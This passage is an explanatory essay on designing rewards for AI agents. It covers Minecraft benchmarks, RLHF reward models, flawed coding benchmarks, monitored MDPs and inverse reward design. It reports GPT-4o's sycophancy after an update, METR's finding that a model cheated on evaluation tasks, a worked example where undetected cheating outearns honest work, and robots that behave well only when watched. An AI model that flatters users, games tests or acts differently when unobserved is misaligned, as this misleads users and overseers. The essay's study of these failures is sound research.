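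UniTeam's agent searched the human recordings for the moment most like its current situation and copied what the person did next. It searched again when the two situations became too different, or after 128 steps at most. Voggite improved on cloning by giving more weight to rare but important actions, such as emptying the bucket. KAIROS returned with a system that both imitated people and learned a reward from their comparisons. It averaged −0.36, slightly below the organisers' cloning program.

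GoUp won by a wide margin with much less learning. Its programmers noticed that every task involves walking around, finding a suitable place and doing something there. They trained networks to recognise caves, animals, flat ground and mountain tops, used a version of VPT for the walking, and wrote scripts for the rest. The house script placed pillars, walls and a door in a fixed sequence.

GoUp's success doesn't undermine the competition, because scripting how to build a house doesn't show that anyone can write a reward function for these tasks. A script is a policy. It contains one way to build a house and no way to tell whether another house is better, much as a cook can follow a recipe without being able to judge a cooking contest. None of the prizewinning methods in either year used a hand-written reward function, although the rules allowed one. This is only weak evidence that writing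 one is hard, because the organisers openly encouraged people to learn from human feedback.

The scripts are stronger evidence against another of the organisers' hopes, that having four different tasks would discourage solutions tailored to each. For a few fixed tasks, someone who knows the game well can still do better by writing a script than by training an agent on recordings or comparisons. Scripting becomes less attractive as the number of tasks grows.

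### Many questions about each video

Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, in *BEDD*, later released the material from the competition to other researchers. It includes nearly 14,000 recordings of people doing the tasks, 361 hours in all, and 3,049 comparisons by 65 judges. The judges also explained their choices and answered more specific questions, such as which player seemed more human. A researcher with a new agent can compare it with 17 existing players without paying to repeat all the old comparisons.

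The extra answers show that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but judges rated it far below them for its choice of location and the quality of its photograph. A single verdict would have hidden this detail, and a program that checked only for falling water would have missed most of the difference.

Milani and colleagues also looked for simple measures that developers could watch during training. People building a house, for example, clicked the right mouse button about 180 times, which is a rough guide to how many blocks they placed. They warn against training an agent to maximise such measures because the measures are easy to exploit. An agent rewarded for right clicks, for instance, could presumably click repeatedly without building a house.

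### Planning in video

The best recent results on these tasks come from Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*. Their system, Mirror, also imitates people, but it learns which keys to press without data on anyone's key presses. A video planner trained on recordings of human players generates the next 1.6 seconds of what a competent player might see. A second network then compares the present screen with the planned video and predicts which actions would lead from one to the other.

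At first the system guesses the wrong actions, and the game doesn't follow the plan. But the game shows what those actions did, so the system can train on the actions and their result as a correct example. Random variation in its actions gets it past steps it has never managed. If the agent can't yet mine a block, the planner keeps generating video of the block being mined until the agent happens to press the right buttons, and the agent can then learn to do it on purpose. Ryu and colleagues also taught the planner when to stop, by training it to generate a grey screen at the point where a person had ended the recording.

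After five hours of practice in the game, Mirror had these success rates in 11 worlds:

| Task | Mirror | Behavioural cloning from VPT | GoUp's scripts | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 82% | 27% | 36% | 95% |
| Waterfall | 36% | 0% | 36% | 100% |
| Pen | 0% | 0% | 18% | 95% |
| House | 0% | 0% | 91% | 100% |

With 11 worlds, one success changes an agent's rate by nine percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little. Four other agents that follow written instructions, including JARVIS-VLA and OpenHA from 2025, found caves in 36 to 45 percent of worlds and failed the other three tasks. VIPER, an older method that rewards an agent for producing video to which a prediction network assigns high probability, failed all four tasks.

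Mirror is good evidence that an agent can learn a task by practising without any reward. Nothing scores its attempts, even for how closely they follow the plan. But it still needs human examples to imitate. It learned first from nearly 3,000 hours of general play, then from recordings of people doing the task itself, such as making a waterfall.

### Could a program do the judging?

Shah, Wild and colleagues expected human judging to cost about $100 per submission, so judging all 504 submissions made in 2022 would have cost around $50,000. The 3,049 published comparisons took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. An agent in Minecraft acts 20 times a second, so people could not judge each action as it happened.

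The judgements were also noisy. In 2021 the judges called about 80 percent of matches a draw. In 2022 the figure was between 28 and 44 percent, depending on the task. It is unclear why it fell, because the agents had improved and the organisers had also changed how they recruited judges. The organisers threw out another 417 answers for poor quality.

Shah, Wild and colleagues considered human judging unavoidable because any other measure would probably need a formal definition of success. A program that could reliably score finished attempts could also score practice attempts, which would give the task a reward function. So a task that is graded automatically shouldn't be called reward-free. But human judgements can also become a reward once somebody trains a network to predict them, and Milani and colleagues released theirs partly to help researchers automate evaluation. BASALT's tasks therefore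 lack a reward only in the sense that nobody has yet built a good one, and the competition doesn't rule out a reward function that could express them.

Many newer Minecraft tests have gone back to automatic checks. *MineCEraft* (2026) grades buildings by applying rules to a log of the blocks an agent placed and removed. In *MineExplorer* (2026), an agent completes a building task when a box around the site contains enough blocks of the right kind, and a search task when it stands near the target and faces it. *VoyagerVision* (2025) used an AI critic to judge whether a structure was finished, and people checked its judgments.

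Ryu and colleagues also used fixed criteria, which they considered fairer than BASALT's vague ones. For the waterfall, the agent had to empty its bucket and finish with the water in view. This criterion works reasonably well as a test of Mirror, which never trained on it and learned where to put waterfalls from people who were trying to make beautiful ones. It would work much worse as a reward, since an agent could earn it by emptying the bucket at its feet and looking down.

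## Chat assistants and work without a checkable answer

The judges in the Minecraft competition were too slow to reward an agent as it practised, and chat assistants have the same problem on a larger scale. Someone who asks for help with a letter of condolence reads the reply, perhaps copies it out, and leaves. The conversation contains no score, and there is no correct letter to compare the reply with. Developers therefore train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two replies people would prefer, and use its prediction as the reward.

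### A reward learned from comparisons

The modern form of the method comes from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, who tried it on simulated robots and Atari games while hiding the real score from the agent. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long. For each pair, they chose the better clip, called the two equal or said they could not compare them, typically in three to five seconds. Meanwhile, the agent practised, with the reward model's predictions as its reward, and the reward model trained on all the answers so far.

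The reward model gives each clip, or each reply in a conversation, a score R. The difference between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer A to B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

If reply A scores 2 and reply B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose A 73 percent of the time. A gap of 2 points would raise this to 88 percent. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1, since only the gap matters.

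Training adjusts the network to make its predictions fit people's answers. The penalty for each answer is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave it. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if the person chooses B, so answers to which the network gave a low probability change it most. This makes careless clicks a problem. If the gap were 10 points, one mistaken answer would add as much penalty as 32 correct answers at a gap of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10 percent of the time. This keeps the predicted probability from going above 95 percent, so the penalty for the same mistake is about 3 instead of 10.

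With 700 human answers per task, the simulated robots learned almost as well as robots trained on the real reward. Atari games were harder. An agent trained on about 5,500 comparisons never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. But in the driving game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the game's own score. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no existing reward function, using 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time.

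These experiments are a good answer to the complaint that the world supplies no reward, at least for behaviour that people can recognise in a two-second clip. The method has since spread well beyond robots. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (Luo, Luo and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 publications on reinforcement learning environments and found a shift from dense hand-written rewards to sparse ones based on preferences. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems in which a language model, rather than a person, makes the comparisons.

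For a chat assistant, a reward model is usually one of several sources of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company was updating ChatGPT at the time. The company started with a network that had learned to predict text, trained it on examples of good replies, and then used reinforcement learning. The model answered a prompt, the answer was scored on several signals, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. The signals covered whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's written rules, and whether users liked it. As with the driving rewards, somebody had to decide how much each signal counted.

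A reward model also has to combine many people's opinions into one number. If raters' preferences form a cycle, like those of the family that could not choose a holiday, the best it can do is score all three options equally. Ordinary disagreement causes a more common problem. Suppose 60 percent of raters prefer a reply that opens with praise and 40 percent prefer a plain one. The reward model will score the reply with praise only 0.41 points higher, but a policy that maximises the score will praise everybody unless it can tell who prefers which or another part of the training holds it back.

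### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear, and by the end of the weekend the problem was clear. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

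The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. The company's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

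For example, using invented numbers, suppose the main signal gives a flattering reply 0.4 points less than an honest one. One change adds 0.3 points for flattery and another adds 0.2. The honest reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering one scores 0.1 higher with both. A policy trained for long enough would then move most of the way towards the flattering reply.

OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. A small number of users who tried the new version also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because the users had responded well.

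The trial with users was a weak check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward also used. A model that had learned to get more approval would do well on those ratings. The expert testers were judging something else and noticed a problem. OpenAI has since promised to hold back a release because of testers' impressions like these, even when the measurements look good.

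In its first explanation, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o / OpenAI News 2025* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This fits Silver and Sutton's distinction between an expert who approves a cake recipe and a person who has eaten the cake. A user who clicks thumbs-up under a recipe is the person the answer was meant to help, but still rates it before seeing the results.

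The episode is also a small test of their proposal that users' satisfaction should correct an agent's other rewards, and in this case satisfaction was part of what needed correcting. But OpenAI was following user feedback, among other things, when it noticed the problem, and it replaced the model within days. The correction worked because the company could switch the model off and because people outside the training loop could see what it was doing. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that no single default personality can suit the 500 million people who were using ChatGPT each week, which limits any reward that averages their opinions.

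### Answers that a program can check

When a developer already knows the answer to a mathematics problem, a program can compare the model's answer with it and give a reward of 1 or 0, so flattery does not help the model. For software, the program can run the model's code and check whether it passes a set of tests. These are called verifiable rewards. They cost almost nothing per attempt, so a model can practise on a large number of problems without anyone reading its work.

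A letter of condolence has no correct answer to check it against, and neither does advice about whether to leave a job. Many other requests can be checked only in part. A program can confirm that a spreadsheet formula gives the right total, but not that a colleague will understand it next year. Even in mathematics, a check on the final answer doesn't cover the model's reasoning, so a solution with two errors that cancel out gets the same reward as a correct one.

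Automatic checks can also fail to measure what they are meant to measure. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of 500 programming problems taken from open-source projects. A model reads a bug report and changes the code, and hidden tests then determine whether it succeeded. Some tests should fail before the fix and pass afterwards, while others check that nothing else has broken. OpenAI created the collection in 2024 by having engineers review 1,699 problems, with three engineers on each, and remove the faulty ones.

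OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second review, of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them:

- In 35.5 percent, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One test looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem never mentioned, so a working repair that used another name failed.
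- In 18.8 percent, the tests were too wide. One problem described a single fault, but its tests came from a code change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1 percent had other flaws.

The 138 problems were not a random sample, since models are more likely to fail flawed problems. But 59.4 percent of 138 is 82 problems, so even if every problem outside the audit was sound, 16 percent of the collection was flawed.

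Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. All the leading models that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions, which suggests that this material was in their training data.

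OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the collection and recommended a newer one, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation a few months later. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken, based on a review by software agents and a researcher that found 200 and a parallel review by engineers that found 249. An independent audit that a commenter describes in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* puts the share of unsolvable tasks at 15 to 24 percent, but it counted a narrower kind of fault.

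The best models had passed 80.3 percent of those 731 tasks, or about 587. If only 531 of the tasks were sound, a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. It could have guessed what the tests required or remembered the original repair, or some tests could have been too easy. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

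These collections are used to examine models, but a reward built from similar tests would have similar faults. When a test rejects a good repair, the model gets 0 for both good and bad attempts and learns little, or it learns to guess the names the test expects. When a test covers too little, an incomplete repair earns full reward, and training makes such repairs more common. The engineers judged insufficient coverage to be the main problem in 9.4 percent of SWE-bench Pro tasks, compared with 4.1 percent for the software agents. A developer who relied on software to clean up the tests might therefore miss many of the ones that most harm training. OpenAI also finds that better models have made such audits much cheaper, so tests may improve.

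### When a pass may not count

Agents under test have sometimes tried to find out how they will be scored. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had to decide how to treat passes that agents obtained by exploiting faults in the test or by using methods the task ruled out. It calls both cheating, and it detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

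METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| How cheating counts | Time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
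| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures robust. Leaving out the cheating left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle estimate is very uncertain. METR concluded from other evidence that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

The tests gave a clear result each time, but METR still had to judge whether the result counted. A developer who uses tests as a reward needs the same judgement for every attempt, and also has to consider how it will affect what the model learns. Suppose a model can solve a hard task properly one time in five, or cheat and always pass. A monitor catches 30 percent of the cheating and changes its reward from 1 to −1. Honest work then earns 0.2 on average, while cheating earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the monitor caught 60 percent, cheating would earn −0.2, less than honest work. But at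 any level of detection, the forms of cheating that the monitor tends to miss earn more than those it tends to catch. METR similarly warns that fewer visible signs of misbehaviour in future models could mean that the models have learned to avoid detection.

### Grading with a written rubric

For work that no test can check, a developer can write a rubric that lists what a good answer should contain and assigns points to each item. A language model checks each answer against the list, and the total points become the reward. The rubric is meant to replace the vague question of whether an answer is good with several questions that are easier to settle.

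Suppose a user writes that her 70-year-old father has been dizzy since this morning. A rubric for grading the reply might give 4 points for describing the signs of a stroke, 4 for explaining when to call an ambulance, and 2 for not presenting a guess as a diagnosis. A reply that only sympathises and recommends rest would get 2 out of 10, even if the user liked it. This is an advantage over thumbs-up ratings, because the rubric's writer can decide what matters before being influenced by an appealing answer.

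Suppose a reply lists fifteen possible causes of dizziness, includes the signs of a stroke, and mentions the ambulance in its last line. It scores 10, the same as a reply of three clear sentences that begins with the ambulance. The short reply would help a frightened reader much more. The designer can add points for putting urgent advice first, then notice some other fault and add points for that. The driving researchers went through the same trial and error when they adjusted their weights. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of the teacher also applies, since the listed items correspond to the part of the job that earns a bonus.

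Graders who share a rubric can still disagree on how to apply it, as Brimi's experiment with trained teachers showed. A single model that grades every answer may be more consistent. But a policy can learn to exploit a consistent mistake more easily than mistakes that vary from grader to grader.

Someone also has to turn a written standard into a check. OpenAI's published rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, but none of the tests required for release measured it. For GDPval, a set of tasks that experts in various fields wrote privately, OpenAI uses trained reviewers to judge each piece of work as a whole. The company describes this as resource-intensive but increasingly necessary. Such grading can measure how good a finished model is, but it is far too slow to reward every attempt during training. A rubric can help score those attempts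 if people regularly compare its scores with their own overall judgments, especially for the answers it scores highest.

### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

A developer can also train a model without an outside judge. The developer asks it the same question many times, takes the most common answer, and gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that reached it. This can improve the model when its mistakes are scattered and its correct answers match.

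Suppose a model takes a test of 100 questions (again with invented numbers). On 70 of them, its most common answer is correct, and it gives that answer 60 percent of the time. On the other 30, its most common answer is wrong, and it answers correctly 20 percent of the time. Its average score is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 = 48 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets all of the 70 questions right and none of the 30, so its score rises to 70 percent even though it was given no correct answers.

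The gain stops there unless practice on some questions also improves the model's understanding of others. On the 30 hard questions, training has removed the occasional correct attempts that an outside judge could have rewarded. The model could also earn the reward more easily by answering "7" to every question, because it would then always agree with itself. A developer who watched only the reward would think that training had gone perfectly. The simulated agent whose caregiver left has the same weakness, although this model never had a caregiver.

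A similar method rewards the model for confidence, for example by using the probability it assigns to its own answer as the reward. A wrong answer held with 90 percent confidence then earns more than a correct one held with 55 percent. The method works only if the model tends to be more confident when it is right. A developer could test that beforehand on questions with known answers, but training on confidence changes the relationship, because the model can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

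Neither method helps much with the letter of condolence. Two good letters will hardly ever match word for word, so there is no most common answer to reward, and a model can be confident in a letter that isn't kind. Agreement can replace a missing answer key only when it is already clear what counts as a good answer. It is most useful for questions with short answers, which a program could check if somebody knew the correct one.

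### Sutton and Karpathy on goals and imitation

In a 2025 interview recorded in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Richard Sutton, who proposed the reward hypothesis, argued that language models lack a real goal. He said that a language model learns what a person would say in a given situation, but not what will happen if the model says it. Predicting the next word is not a goal in Sutton's sense because it does not change anything in the world. Without a goal, he argued, there is "no right thing to say", so a model has nothing to check its knowledge against as it goes along.

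Patel objected that developers do give these models goals, such as solving difficult mathematics problems. Sutton accepted that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he thought mathematics was a special case, because we can compute the consequences of assumptions but have to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience.

His description fits the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text, better than a finished chat assistant. Reinforcement learning from a reward model does make some replies better than others. That reward comes from the environment under the definition in Sutton's own textbook. He could still object that the reward model predicts people's opinion of a reply and doesn't measure its effects. The GPT-4o update shows that this difference matters, but a model trained to please people still has a goal, though it may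 be the wrong one.

In *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel interviews Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI who disagrees with Sutton's argument and doubts that animals learn the way Sutton describes. A newborn zebra runs after its mother within minutes, too soon to have learned this by trial and error, so most of the ability comes from evolution. Developers cannot rerun evolution, so they train models to imitate human text as a rough substitute and then add reinforcement learning. Karpathy says the result is more like a ghost than an animal, and he regards it as a different kind of intelligence, not a failed copy of ours.

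Karpathy also thinks that people make little use of reinforcement learning for intellectual work such as solving problems, though they may learn to throw a ball into a hoop that way. If he is right, a reward function is a poor model of how people learn to write a letter or prove a theorem, even if someone could write one that ranks the results correctly. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI, disagrees in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*. He thinks people do use reinforcement learning on intellectual tasks, because assuming so helps him predict their behavior and his own. Both men are relying on impressions. McDougle's experiment, in which people learned from arbitrary pictures, gives Mowshowitz some support, but choosing between a few options is very different from proving a theorem.

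Sutton and Karpathy disagree most sharply about where a learner should start. Sutton thinks it should try things and see what works. He accepts that people also learn from each other, as in Patel's example of Arctic hunters whose elders teach them how to catch and prepare a seal, but he regards this as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with squirrels. He also expects systems that learn from experience to outperform those that begin with human knowledge, as he thinks has always happened in the history of AI.

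Karpathy's best evidence against this comes from his own work at OpenAI on an agent meant to learn to use web pages by pressing keys and clicking the mouse. An agent that starts by pressing keys at random almost never completes a task, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Developers now train similar agents successfully by starting with a language model, which has already learned roughly what people do on a web page. The Minecraft results are similar, since every agent that did well there began with recordings of people. This is good evidence that imitation makes a rare reward easier to reach, but it doesn't show how far a system can go once it gets rewards regularly, which is what Sutton's prediction is about.

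Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence. The kind of assistant he wants would learn from what happened after it replied. For a program or a recipe, that could be much better than learning from a thumbs-up. But an assistant that helped write a condolence letter could learn from the outcome only if the recipient told the sender how it felt to read the letter, and the sender then told the assistant.

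## A household agent whose owner is sometimes away

A household robot might spill water on the kitchen floor while its owner is at work. The owner would mind the wet floor but isn't there to complain, and the robot still has to decide what to do next. An assistant that drafts a condolence letter is in the same position, because the letter has its effect even if the assistant never hears about it.

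### Work that counts when nobody sees it

Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024), in *Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, deal with this by adding a second process to the usual environment. The environment still generates a reward r after every action. The new process, called the monitor, determines whether the agent sees it. The monitor might be an owner who comes and goes, or a sensor that covers only part of the house. What the agent observes is

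r̂ = r when the monitor shows the reward

r̂ = ⊥ when it does not

The symbol ⊥ means the agent observed no reward value, which is different from observing a reward of 0. The agent can influence the monitor, for example by moving to a room with sensors or waiting until the owner is home. The monitor also has its own reward, m, which may be negative if watching takes up somebody's time. The agent has to maximise the discounted sum of r + m, including every r it never saw.

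Under this definition, a robot gains nothing by breaking a sensor or saving its careless work for when the owner is out. If we instead treated the owner's annoyance on coming home as a delayed reward, a spill that dried before the owner returned would not be penalized, and the robot would have to remember everything it did all day to work out what the owner was annoyed about.

Michael Bowling, who helped prove which goals a reward can express, also helped develop this framework. A reward still defines the task, so the framework fits the modest reading of the reward hypothesis, but it drops the ambitious reading because the agent may not receive that reward.

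### Reading silence as zero

A learning program needs a numerical reward for every step, and 0 is the obvious choice when it receives none. Suppose washing up is worth 1, spilling water is worth −1, and being watched is worth −0.2.

| What the robot does | True value | Value if silence counts as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Washes up while watched | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Washes up alone | 1 | 0 |
| Spills water while watched | −1.2 | −1.2 |
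| Spills water alone | −1 | 0 |

The robot should wash up even when its owner is away. If it treats a missing reward as 0, it prefers to wash up in front of its owner, and when alone it values washing up and flooding the kitchen equally. Parisi and colleagues found this pattern in a three-by-three grid, where their agent crossed squares with a 10-point penalty when nobody was watching and asked for monitoring when it was about to collect a reward. Replacing 0 with another constant would not solve the problem, because good and bad unwatched work would still have the same value.

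The program could also ignore the steps without a reward when it learns. It would then learn only from what it did while its owner was watching, so it would keep trying to be watched.

A better solution is a reward model. The agent records what each action earned whenever it sees the reward, and uses the average of those records when it doesn't. The model's input doesn't include whether anyone is watching, so it predicts the same reward for a spill either way. Parisi and colleagues prove that this leads to the best policy in a small enough world if the agent can keep returning to every situation, every reward is visible at least some of the time, and the monitor never shows a false reward.

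### Rewards that are hard or impossible to see

Collecting those observations takes deliberate effort. Many exploration methods rely on optimism: the agent assumes anything untried is excellent and lowers its estimate when the reward is worse than expected. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) gives an example where this fails. An agent in a corridor can collect a small coin nearby or a large one at the far end, but it sees a coin's value only if it has first pushed a button, which carries a penalty. It expects a lot from both coins, so it takes the nearer one. Because it doesn't see the reward, it can't correct its estimate, so it keeps taking the same coin and never has a reason to accept the penalty for pushing the button. The paper's solution is to regularly send the agent to whatever it has tried least, even if that looks unpromising, and to do so less often as the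 agent gains experience.

Some rewards stay hidden whatever the agent does, such as those for work in an attic the owner never visits. In *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues (2025) have the agent assume the worst about these rewards. In their example, one path leads to a snake, another to gold, and a third to either a snake or a treasure worth more than the gold, but the agent can never see which. After enough attempts to find out, it assumes the third path leads to a snake and takes the gold.

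An agent that becomes pessimistic too early may ignore rewards that are merely hard to see. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore have their agent alternate between the cautious plan and one meant only to observe rewards. It learned faster than earlier programs on more than four dozen small test problems. In a house, though, a robot that assumes the worst might never sweep the attic, even if the owner would have been glad to have it swept.

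### Plants, then cacti

Those experiments used worlds small enough for a program to list every state in a table. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, instead used neural networks to control a simulated robot that waters eight plants in a room of 100 squares. The reward is 1 for watering a dry plant, −1 for watering a wet one, and −0.2 for pouring water on the floor. The room has more than 10²¹ possible states, so the robot has to apply what it learns in one state to others like it.

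In one test, the robot could ask for monitoring, which reduced its reward by 0.2 a step. With a reward model, it soon stopped asking and came close to the best possible return. When it treated missing rewards as 0, it asked all the time, and when it ignored the steps with missing rewards, it asked whenever it watered a plant.

In another test, the robot saw its rewards only in the left half of the room. In theory this problem has no solution, because the robot can't observe anything that rules out a house where the plants on the right should stay dry. The robot still did almost equally well in both halves, because its network generalized from dry plants on the left to those on the right.

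The same assumption caused trouble when Mohammedalamen and Bowling put cacti in the right half. Watering a cactus gave a reward of −1, but the robot never saw this penalty and watered the cacti about as often as the plants. The reward model's average squared error was more than two billion times larger in the unwatched half than in the watched half. This ratio exaggerates the harm. Rewards in this room run from −1 to 1, so the squared error for a cactus can hardly be much above 4. The ratio is so large mainly because the error in the watched half was close to zero. A developer who tested the model wherever testing was possible would therefore have found it almost perfect.

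To make the robot more careful, the researchers trained 500 reward models from different random starting points. Such models tend to agree about familiar plants and disagree about unfamiliar ones. The program repeatedly drew ten of the models and improved the policy using either the most pessimistic one or the average of the five most pessimistic. In a garden with several unfamiliar kinds of plant, a robot with an ordinary reward model watered one of them about four times per episode (95 percent confidence interval 0.8 to 8). The cautious robots watered it about a fifth as often and still looked after the ordinary plants. But they had learned nothing about this plant, so if it had needed water, their caution would have harmed it.

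### When asking has a price

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Krueger, Evans and colleagues study an agent that, at each step, chooses an action and decides whether to observe the reward at a fixed cost c. The agent tries to maximise its total reward, observed or not, minus the total cost of observing. In a clinical trial, for instance, the reward is the patient's outcome, and measuring it may require an expensive test.

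Suppose a robot cooks dinner every night. Method A is worth 0.6 a night to the owner. Method B is new, and is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0. Asking the owner costs 0.5 and settles the matter. If the robot tries B on the first night and asks, it gets 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. After that it uses B if B was good and A if it was not, which averages 0.8 a night. Over N nights, the totals are

trying B and asking: 0.8 × (N − 1)

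staying with A: 0.6 × N

The two options are equal at four nights, and asking is better beyond that. Over 30 nights, asking yields 23.2 instead of 18. If the penalty for asking were 2 instead of 0.5, asking would be worthwhile only over twelve nights or more.

An optimistic robot would do worse than either. It would assume that B was worth 1 and cook it every night. It would never ask, because cooking B and asking always looks 0.5 worse than cooking B without asking. On average it would get 0.5 a night, which is less than it would get from cooking A.

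The agent should also ask early, since in the example it loses 0.2 for each night it delays. Krueger and colleagues show that, for repeated choices like this one, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. An agent that doesn't ask tonight will know no more tomorrow and will have fewer nights left to use an answer.

Unreliable answers make it harder to decide when to stop asking. If the owner's verdict is right only 60 percent of the time, one favourable answer raises the chance that B is good from 50 to 60 percent. B is then worth 0.6 a night, the same as A, so a robot that considers one question at a time would conclude that asking is useless. Two favourable answers would raise the chance to 69 percent and make B the better choice. Krueger and colleagues therefore estimate how many questions it would take to change the agent's choice, and compare the total penalty for asking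 them with what the agent could lose by settling on its current favourite.

Some questions are never worth asking. For example, a chess program gains nothing by asking what the starting position is worth, because every game begins there. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) relates the problem to an established kind of planning that treats the agent's uncertainty as part of its state, so a plan can account for what the agent will know later.

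Real owners are harder to consult than the model allows. It assumes that the owner answers at once and only about the latest action, so it cannot represent an owner who returns at six and comments on a spill at noon. It also applies the same penalty to every question, whereas people tend to find the tenth question of an evening more irritating than the first. The experiments were small and preliminary, and in one of them an agent that never asked did remarkably well when the penalty for asking was high.

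### The written reward as evidence

An owner who goes out may leave instructions, and a written reward function is one kind. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a robot should treat the reward function as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations she had in mind. In their example, an engineer, Alice, expects her robot to encounter grass and dirt paths. She writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot then comes across lava, which Alice never thought about.

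Their method, inverse reward design, assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they are designing for:

P(w | w*) ∝ exp(β · V(w, w*))

Here w is the reward function that the designer wrote and w* is the one she really wants. V(w, w*) is how good the behaviour produced by w would be, judged by w*, in the training environment. The number β measures how skilled the robot thinks the designer is, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Bayes' rule then turns this around to give a belief about what she wants:

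P(w* | w) ∝ P(w | w*) · P(w*)

Suppose Alice can write only "prefer dirt" or "prefer grass". Behaviour that matches her real preference is worth 1, the opposite is worth 0, and β is 3. If she prefers dirt, she writes "prefer dirt" with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95 percent. If she prefers grass, she writes it by mistake 5 percent of the time. A robot that starts by treating both preferences as equally likely and reads "prefer dirt" should therefore be 95 percent sure that she prefers dirt.

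But the training ground had no lava, so V is the same whether Alice dreads lava or doesn't care about it. She would have written the same thing in either case, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change. Suppose the direct route across the lava is worth 5 if lava is harmless and −100 if it is harmful, while the route around it is worth 4. A robot that guards against the worse possibility takes the route around the lava.

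Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world they call Lavaland. A robot that took the written reward literally went straight through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design avoided it. In another test, two sensors whose readings had always matched during training now conflicted, and some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. The literal robot went to those squares, while the other robot went to a target that registered on both sensors. In the harder versions, Alice had not built a lava detector, so the robot had to detect from raw sensor readings that the ground was unfamiliar.

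The method depends on a model of the designer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that the robot has to know which reward functions she was choosing from and how an agent would behave under each. The robot also has to know the training environment and assume that the reward function she wrote works reasonably well there. That assumption fits the driving researchers better than the Hungry Thirsty players whose reward functions failed even in the easiest arrangement. A smaller β allows for clumsier designers, but the robot then learns less from the reward functions they write.

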